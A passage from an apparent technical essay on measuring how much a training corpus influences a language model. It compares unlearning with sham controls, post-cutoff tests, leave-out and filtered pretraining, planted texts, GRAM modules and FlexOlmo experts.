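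Yang answers that unlearning will improve in the longer term, making the test stricter. Better methods should leave less residual knowledge and do less damage, but they don't determine what belongs in the closure. For theorems, Yang would remove the prerequisite lemmas, and a better method would remove them more completely, leaving the model more of them to prove again for itself. The mathematicians who first proved the theorem usually had those lemmas to work from, so a model could fail this test and still be capable of the original discovery.

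### Using results published after training

Researchers can avoid unlearning by testing a model on a result published after its training data ends. The model's weights are unchanged, so it keeps all the premises it had, and nobody has to define a forget-closure. If the result was absent from the training data, the model cannot have memorised it.

However, the end date of a training corpus is less definite than it sounds. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. The model's knowledge of events fades gradually, starting before 1840, partly because the court chronicles in its training data stop at 1820 and the next reign's were not compiled until 1856. Modern corpora presumably also thin out near their end dates, since people keep writing about a discovery for years. Later text can also slip into the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026),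 which tests historical models on 2,344 dated events, notes that even a correct answer about an event before the cutoff could come from a later account. To test a model on a recent scientific result, researchers would also need to look for earlier preprints, talks and partial solutions, and check that later stages of training added no newer text.

A model trained only on old text leaves a much longer gap between its training data and the discovery. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), learned from English text published before 1930, decades before KMP. But that text would also contain nothing about electronic computers or programming languages, so Talkie might fail to invent KMP only because it lacks that background. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute,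 because later knowledge still affects its answers.

Testing on new results also gives researchers less control. They can't choose a familiar algorithm or compare the same model with and without knowledge of it, and they can't reuse a result to test newer models that have trained on it. Failure is hard to interpret because the new result may be more difficult than KMP. But a verified success, if a careful search finds no leaks, is stronger evidence of discovery than rediscovery by an unlearned model, which may still have the answer in its weights.

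## Designs that support a stronger causal claim

Some studies have to use unlearning because retraining an existing model would cost too much. Controls can then show how much of a drop in score comes from the procedure itself. The most useful control is probably sham unlearning, in which researchers run the same procedure on an equal amount of text that should not affect the test score. If unlearning this irrelevant text lowers the score by 5 points and unlearning the corpus lowers it by 8, researchers should not attribute the whole 8-point drop to the corpus.

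### Controls for a study that must use unlearning

Each control can detect some errors but will miss others.

| Control | Error it can detect | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sham unlearning on irrelevant text of equal size | Damage that the procedure does whatever the text | Extra damage from text that resembles the test; residual knowledge |
| Equal amounts of updating for every corpus | A ranking that only follows the amount of updating | Equal updates that do unequal damage or leave unequal residue |
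| Scores plotted along the whole run | An estimate that depends on the stopping point | A wrong estimate that stays level, for instance because the score has reached chance |
| Several methods and seeds | Random variation and the quirks of one method | Errors that all the methods share |
| A task known not to depend on the corpus | Damage to that task | Damage to other tasks; residual knowledge |
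| A task known to depend on the corpus | Failure to remove what the corpus taught | Damage that lowers the score for the wrong reason |
| Separate tests for residual knowledge | Facts that survived | Facts the tests cannot reach; collateral damage |

Choosing the sham text involves a compromise. Suppose the source corpus is Wikipedia and the test consists of history questions. Product manuals probably contribute almost nothing to the answers, but unlearning them may damage different abilities than unlearning Wikipedia does. Encyclopaedia articles written after the model's training ended are a closer match, and their true influence is zero because the model never trained on them. But unlearning them may also remove some of what the model learned from Wikipedia, so subtracting the resulting drop in test performance would remove part of Wikipedia's real influence. Researchers could run both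 kinds of sham. The estimate is likely to include too much damage if they subtract the drop from unlearning the manuals, and to leave out some influence if they subtract the drop from unlearning the new articles.

"Equal amounts of updating" can mean the same number of steps, the same distance moved by the weights or the same rise in loss on the forget set. A researcher usually cannot keep all three equal, because some texts take more steps than others to reach a given loss. If switching measures changes a ranking, the ranking is not reliable enough to guide decisions about data.

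Plotting the sham runs on the same graph as the corpus run shows how much the estimate depends on when the updates end. The stopping point matters little if the gap between the curves settles at a steady value, but it still matters if the gap keeps widening.

Researchers need evidence that one control task depends on the corpus and that the other does not. For the first, they could use made-up facts that they added to the corpus before training, or facts that they have confirmed appear nowhere else by searching the remaining data. The second should be close to the corpus in subject or format, because a distant task could miss most of the damage, as plain questions did in Ling and colleagues' tests of RMU.

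Researchers can use Deeb and Roger's retraining method to test whether knowledge survives unlearning, but a positive result does not measure how many benchmark points that knowledge adds.

### An invented example with three sham runs

Suppose unlearning a corpus lowers a model's benchmark score by 8 points, and three sham runs lower it by 4, 5 and 6 points. The average sham drop is 5 points, which leaves a difference of 3.

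By the error formula, the loss in the corpus run equals the true influence, minus the points kept by residual knowledge, plus the points lost to damage. If the sham text has no influence on the benchmark, the loss in a sham run is all damage. The difference is therefore

3 = influence − residue + (damage in the corpus run − average damage in the sham runs).

The 3 points equal the influence if there is no residue and the damage is the same in all the runs. Other combinations produce exactly the same four scores:

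| Damage in the corpus run | Points kept by residual knowledge | True influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the corpus contributes nothing to the benchmark, but its text resembles the test questions more than the sham text does, so unlearning it does more damage. This is quite likely in practice, because researchers choose sham text that is unlike the test. In the third row, the damage is the same, but more than half of the corpus's contribution remains in the model. Sham runs cannot reveal this, because the sham text made no contribution that could remain.

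Three sham runs are also too few. Even if the corpus had no influence and unlearning it did no special damage, its run would have the largest loss of the four by chance one time in four. If losses are roughly normally distributed and vary equally for all the texts, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is −2 to 8 points. With the same average and spread, six sham runs would be enough to exclude zero.

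A task known to depend on the corpus could help correct for residue, the influence that remains after unlearning. Suppose the corpus includes planted facts that add 10 points to the model's score on a test of those facts, and unlearning removes only 4 of those points after an adjustment for damage. If unlearning also removed 40 per cent of the corpus's contribution to the benchmark, a 3-point drop there would imply a total contribution of 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points. But facts that appear often are harder to unlearn, and skills may not behave like facts, so 7.5 is only an illustration of how far the corpus's influence could exceed the measured drop.

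### Leave-out training of small models

Training small models with and without the corpus avoids both residue and collateral damage, and it takes much less compute than retraining at full size. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data takes about a hundredth of the compute. A researcher comparing 48 corpora would need one model trained on all of them and 48 models that each leave one out. At this smaller scale, all 49 would take about half as much compute as a single full-size run. With three seeds for each, they would take about one and a half times as much as that run.

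In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) criticise leave-one-out methods for giving no credit to information that several training examples share. For the same reason, a developer who might drop several overlapping corpora should also train models that leave out combinations of them.

Applying the answer to a large model is harder. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give some evidence on how influence changes with model size. They trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the data in proportion. At each size, they compared a model trained on everything with one trained on everything except Lisp code and papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

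Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the full model needed to predict a kind of text as well as the fully trained model without the excluded data. A ratio of 1 means that leaving the data out made no difference. On general text, the ratio stayed high at every model size. On the excluded subjects, it fell as the models grew, so the missing text mattered more to larger models. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while large models learn more about specific subjects.

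If so, results from small models will tend to understate the influence of specialised sources. A specialised source could also rank below a general one that matters less at full size. Training at several sizes would show whether the ranking is changing, although any projection beyond the largest model trained would still be a guess. The evidence is limited for the largest models, with only one run per condition at 2 billion parameters and above, and it concerns prediction loss. On hard benchmarks, small models may score no better than chance with or without the corpus, so its influence can't be measured.

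### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

*Deep Ignorance* reports a leave-out comparison of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained one model on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on versions without text related to biological threats.

The keyword filter rejects any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 biology terms. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version passes those documents to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the target subject, and rejects only the ones the classifier selects. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so this is an equal-steps comparison.

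The table gives accuracy in per cent for the unfiltered model and the four filtered ones. The main training stage used 500 billion tokens, and a final stage with more scientific text used 50 billion. The multiple-choice biology test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the separate-answers version, the researchers never show the model the options together and instead compare the probability it gives to each. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either version. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

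| Filter in main stage / final stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, separate answers | MMLU | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 47.08 |
| Keywords / keywords | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 47.29 |
| Keywords / classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 54.05 |
| Classifier / classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 | 51.81 |
| Classifier / keywords | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 | 48.86 |

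By this comparison, the text removed by the keyword filter influenced the score by 7.6 points on the multiple-choice test and 11.9 points on a test of the same subject with separate answers. Even in a clean leave-out comparison, the measured influence therefore depends on how researchers ask the questions. One filter also appears to improve the LAMBADA score by 7 points, although biology text has little obvious connection with completing ordinary passages. Each condition has only one model, so readers cannot tell whether this is a real effect or random variation.

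The filters remove text on a subject from every source, so the results do not measure the influence of a named source such as Wikipedia. They also remove a good deal of text on other subjects. On two sets of labelled test documents, the keyword list flagged 98 per cent of the documents on the target subject, but only 44 to 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The comparison correctly measures the influence of the removed documents as a group, but this is not exactly the influence of threat-related text.

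Two further tests show how a model that lacks knowledge differs from one in which that knowledge is suppressed. When EleutherAI fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models' knowledge of the subject did not improve. A model that had undergone circuit breaking, which pushes its activations on the forget set away from their usual directions, quickly recovered its knowledge. The researchers also gave models a passage containing the answer to each question. The filtered models used the passage about as readily as the unfiltered one, while circuit breaking made models worse at finding the answer in the passage.

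This second test would be easy to add to an ablation study that relies on unlearning. If an unlearned model cannot use information supplied in the prompt, it has probably lost an ability that a leave-out model would have.

Training each model took about 15,600 hours on H100 processors, or five days on 128 of them. The compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to each run's computation. Training at this price is affordable for a few comparisons but not for 48 corpora with several seeds each.

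### Planting texts in paired models

Planting known texts in the training data gives researchers much tighter control. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions.

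They assigned each added text at random to appear a set number of times, from zero to 256. This makes it possible to measure the effect within a single model:

effect of k copies = average score on texts inserted k times − average score on texts inserted zero times.

Because the assignment was random, the two groups should differ only in the number of copies, apart from chance. Both scores come from the same model, so differences between training runs do not directly affect the comparison. Wei and colleagues also removed 7,540 documents in the original data that matched the added texts, to keep the counts accurate. To check whether different kinds of text interfered with one another, they trained three smaller models, each with only one kind, and found closely matching results.

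The experiments show that the influence of a text depends on the rest of the training. Models trained on a corpus of 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion, given the same number of copies of the texts. The final model had not memorised texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training, and it memorised more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A developer who asks what a source contributed should therefore say how much other data there was and when in training the source appeared.

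The planted texts also provide a test of unlearning on pretraining material, with a retrained reference at eight billion parameters. Wei and colleagues took the texts inserted 256 times, tried to unlearn half of them and checked whether the model kept the other half. A successful method would match the standard model on the first half and leave the second unchanged. None of the three methods tested, including RMU, did this, and all three reduced the model's retention of the second half. That half is a good control for damage because its texts come from the same collections as the forget set and appeared equally often.

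Planted texts provide weaker evidence about natural corpora. All the copies together made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller training set, and a passage repeated 256 times is very different from millions of varied articles. The tests also mostly measure memorisation. Training on benchmark questions raised scores on those questions, but scores on unseen questions from the same benchmarks improved little or not at all, and sometimes fell. A source such as GitHub, however, may influence a model mainly by teaching it skills that carry over to new problems. The project took about 200,000 hours on A100 processors, although other researchers can now reuse the models.

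### Models with removable parts

A developer can also build a model with a separate part for each corpus, then switch off the part for the corpus being studied. The developer can then make many comparisons from one training run. Whether these are equivalent to leaving the corpus out of training depends on what the rest of the model learned from it.

Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (**GRAM**). In each layer, GRAM adds a small module for every special subject next to a large core that is always active. On a batch of virology text, for example, the model uses both the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. To remove the subject, the developer switches the module off.

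The test used children's stories, models with about 26 million parameters, and four removable story topics. The table gives compute ratios, with the full model at 1. Filtering, which means training without the removed topics, gives the leave-out result. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains the finished model to spread its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. The last column gives the result after brief retraining on a few stories from the removed topics.

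| Method | Other stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM, modules off | 0.938 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

GRAM comes close to filtering in all three columns. MaxEnt puts the loss from removing a topic at 0.160, about a quarter below the leave-out figure of 0.220, though its results vary enough between runs that this gap could be chance. The difference is clearer in the last column, where retraining brings the unlearned model almost back to the full model's level but the filtered model only part of the way. Filtering also provides the baseline that earlier relearning tests lacked.

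In 800-million-parameter models, GRAM also did about as well as filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM covered five combinations of subjects in one training run, while filtering needed five. A developer can switch GRAM's four modules on or off in 16 combinations, all of which are needed to calculate Shapley values exactly. However, each filtered model included at most one of the four subjects, so the comparison doesn't test combinations of two or more.

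Switching off a GRAM module is not the same as never having trained on its data. In the 800-million-parameter model, half of the batches on a special subject also updated the core, so the core may retain some of what the model learned from them. Switching the module off could also remove some general knowledge, because the modules trained on general text too. One module, chosen at random each time, was active on a fifth of the general batches, so each of the four trained on about 5 per cent of the 16 billion general tokens, or 800 million. Each module's own subject had only 40 million tokens, repeated three or four times. However, Roland and colleagues found that switching a module off did not change performance on general text.

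These errors seem small on average but can be larger for a single subject. For one story topic, the compute ratio was 0.65 with filtering and 0.61 with GRAM. The special subjects in the larger models also made up only 1 per cent of the data, so the results do not show that a module could hold the contribution of a source as large and varied as GitHub.

**FlexOlmo** (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) separates the data more strictly. The project, led by Ai2, lets data owners contribute to a model without sharing their data. It starts with a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner takes a copy, freezes the original weights and trains a new part, called an expert, on their own data. The finished model combines the public expert with seven others, for news, code, mathematics and other kinds of text. A router chooses which four of the eight experts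 process each token.

Removing an expert and its entry in the router leaves weights that never trained on that owner's data, so Shi and colleagues describe the removal as guaranteed. They also describe an optional step that improves the router by tuning it on public texts that resemble each private collection. This step weakens the guarantee because a classifier trained on the private data selects those texts. Skipping it lowered the average score over the full set of tests modestly, from 52.4 to 51.3.

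Removing the news expert from FlexOlmo made the model worse at writing news and changed its performance little on unrelated tasks. This measures what the expert adds to FlexOlmo, which may differ from what news data would add to an ordinary model. Because the experts train separately, removing one cannot show how its data would have helped a jointly trained model learn from other sources.

Removing an expert also removes billions of parameters and the 50 billion tokens of training that went into them. To separate the effect of the data from that of the extra capacity and training, researchers could compare the news expert with one trained for just as long on more public text. This would resemble the equal-steps comparison and require training one more expert.

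Neither GRAM nor FlexOlmo can isolate the influence of a corpus in a model already trained on mixed data. A developer can add FlexOlmo experts to an existing model, as Shi and colleagues did with mathematics and code, but this measures only the influence of the new data.

### The designs compared

The claims in the last column assume enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

| Design | Question it answers | Main error | Strongest claim it allows |
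|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning without controls | How does the score change after these updates? | Unknown damage and residue | The procedure changed the score |
| Unlearning with sham runs and other controls | Does unlearning this corpus cost more than unlearning irrelevant text? | Unequal damage; residue | The corpus run had an effect beyond the procedure's usual damage, which is some evidence of influence |
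| Unlearning checked against retraining, as with UnTrac and GUDA | Do the estimates agree with retraining where researchers can test both? | Different accuracy on other models and corpora | The method ranks sources about as well as it did in the test, in similar settings |
| Leave-out training of small models | What does the corpus contribute at this size? | Influence that changes with size | The corpus has this influence on small models |
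| Filtered pretraining | What do the removed documents contribute to a model of this size? | A filter that removes the wrong text | These documents have this influence, compared with the text that replaced them |
| Planted texts in paired models | What does seeing a text a given number of times do? | Planted texts that differ from natural ones | These texts, at these counts, caused this effect |
| GRAM modules | What would a model trained without this subject score, approximately? | Learning that crosses between the core and the modules | The subject has about this influence, if filtered models confirm the match |
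| FlexOlmo experts | What does a separately trained expert add? | No effects between sources during training; fewer parameters after removal | The expert adds this much to this model |
| Leave-out training at full size | What does the corpus contribute to the model itself? | Random variation when cost limits the number of runs | The corpus has this influence under this training procedure |
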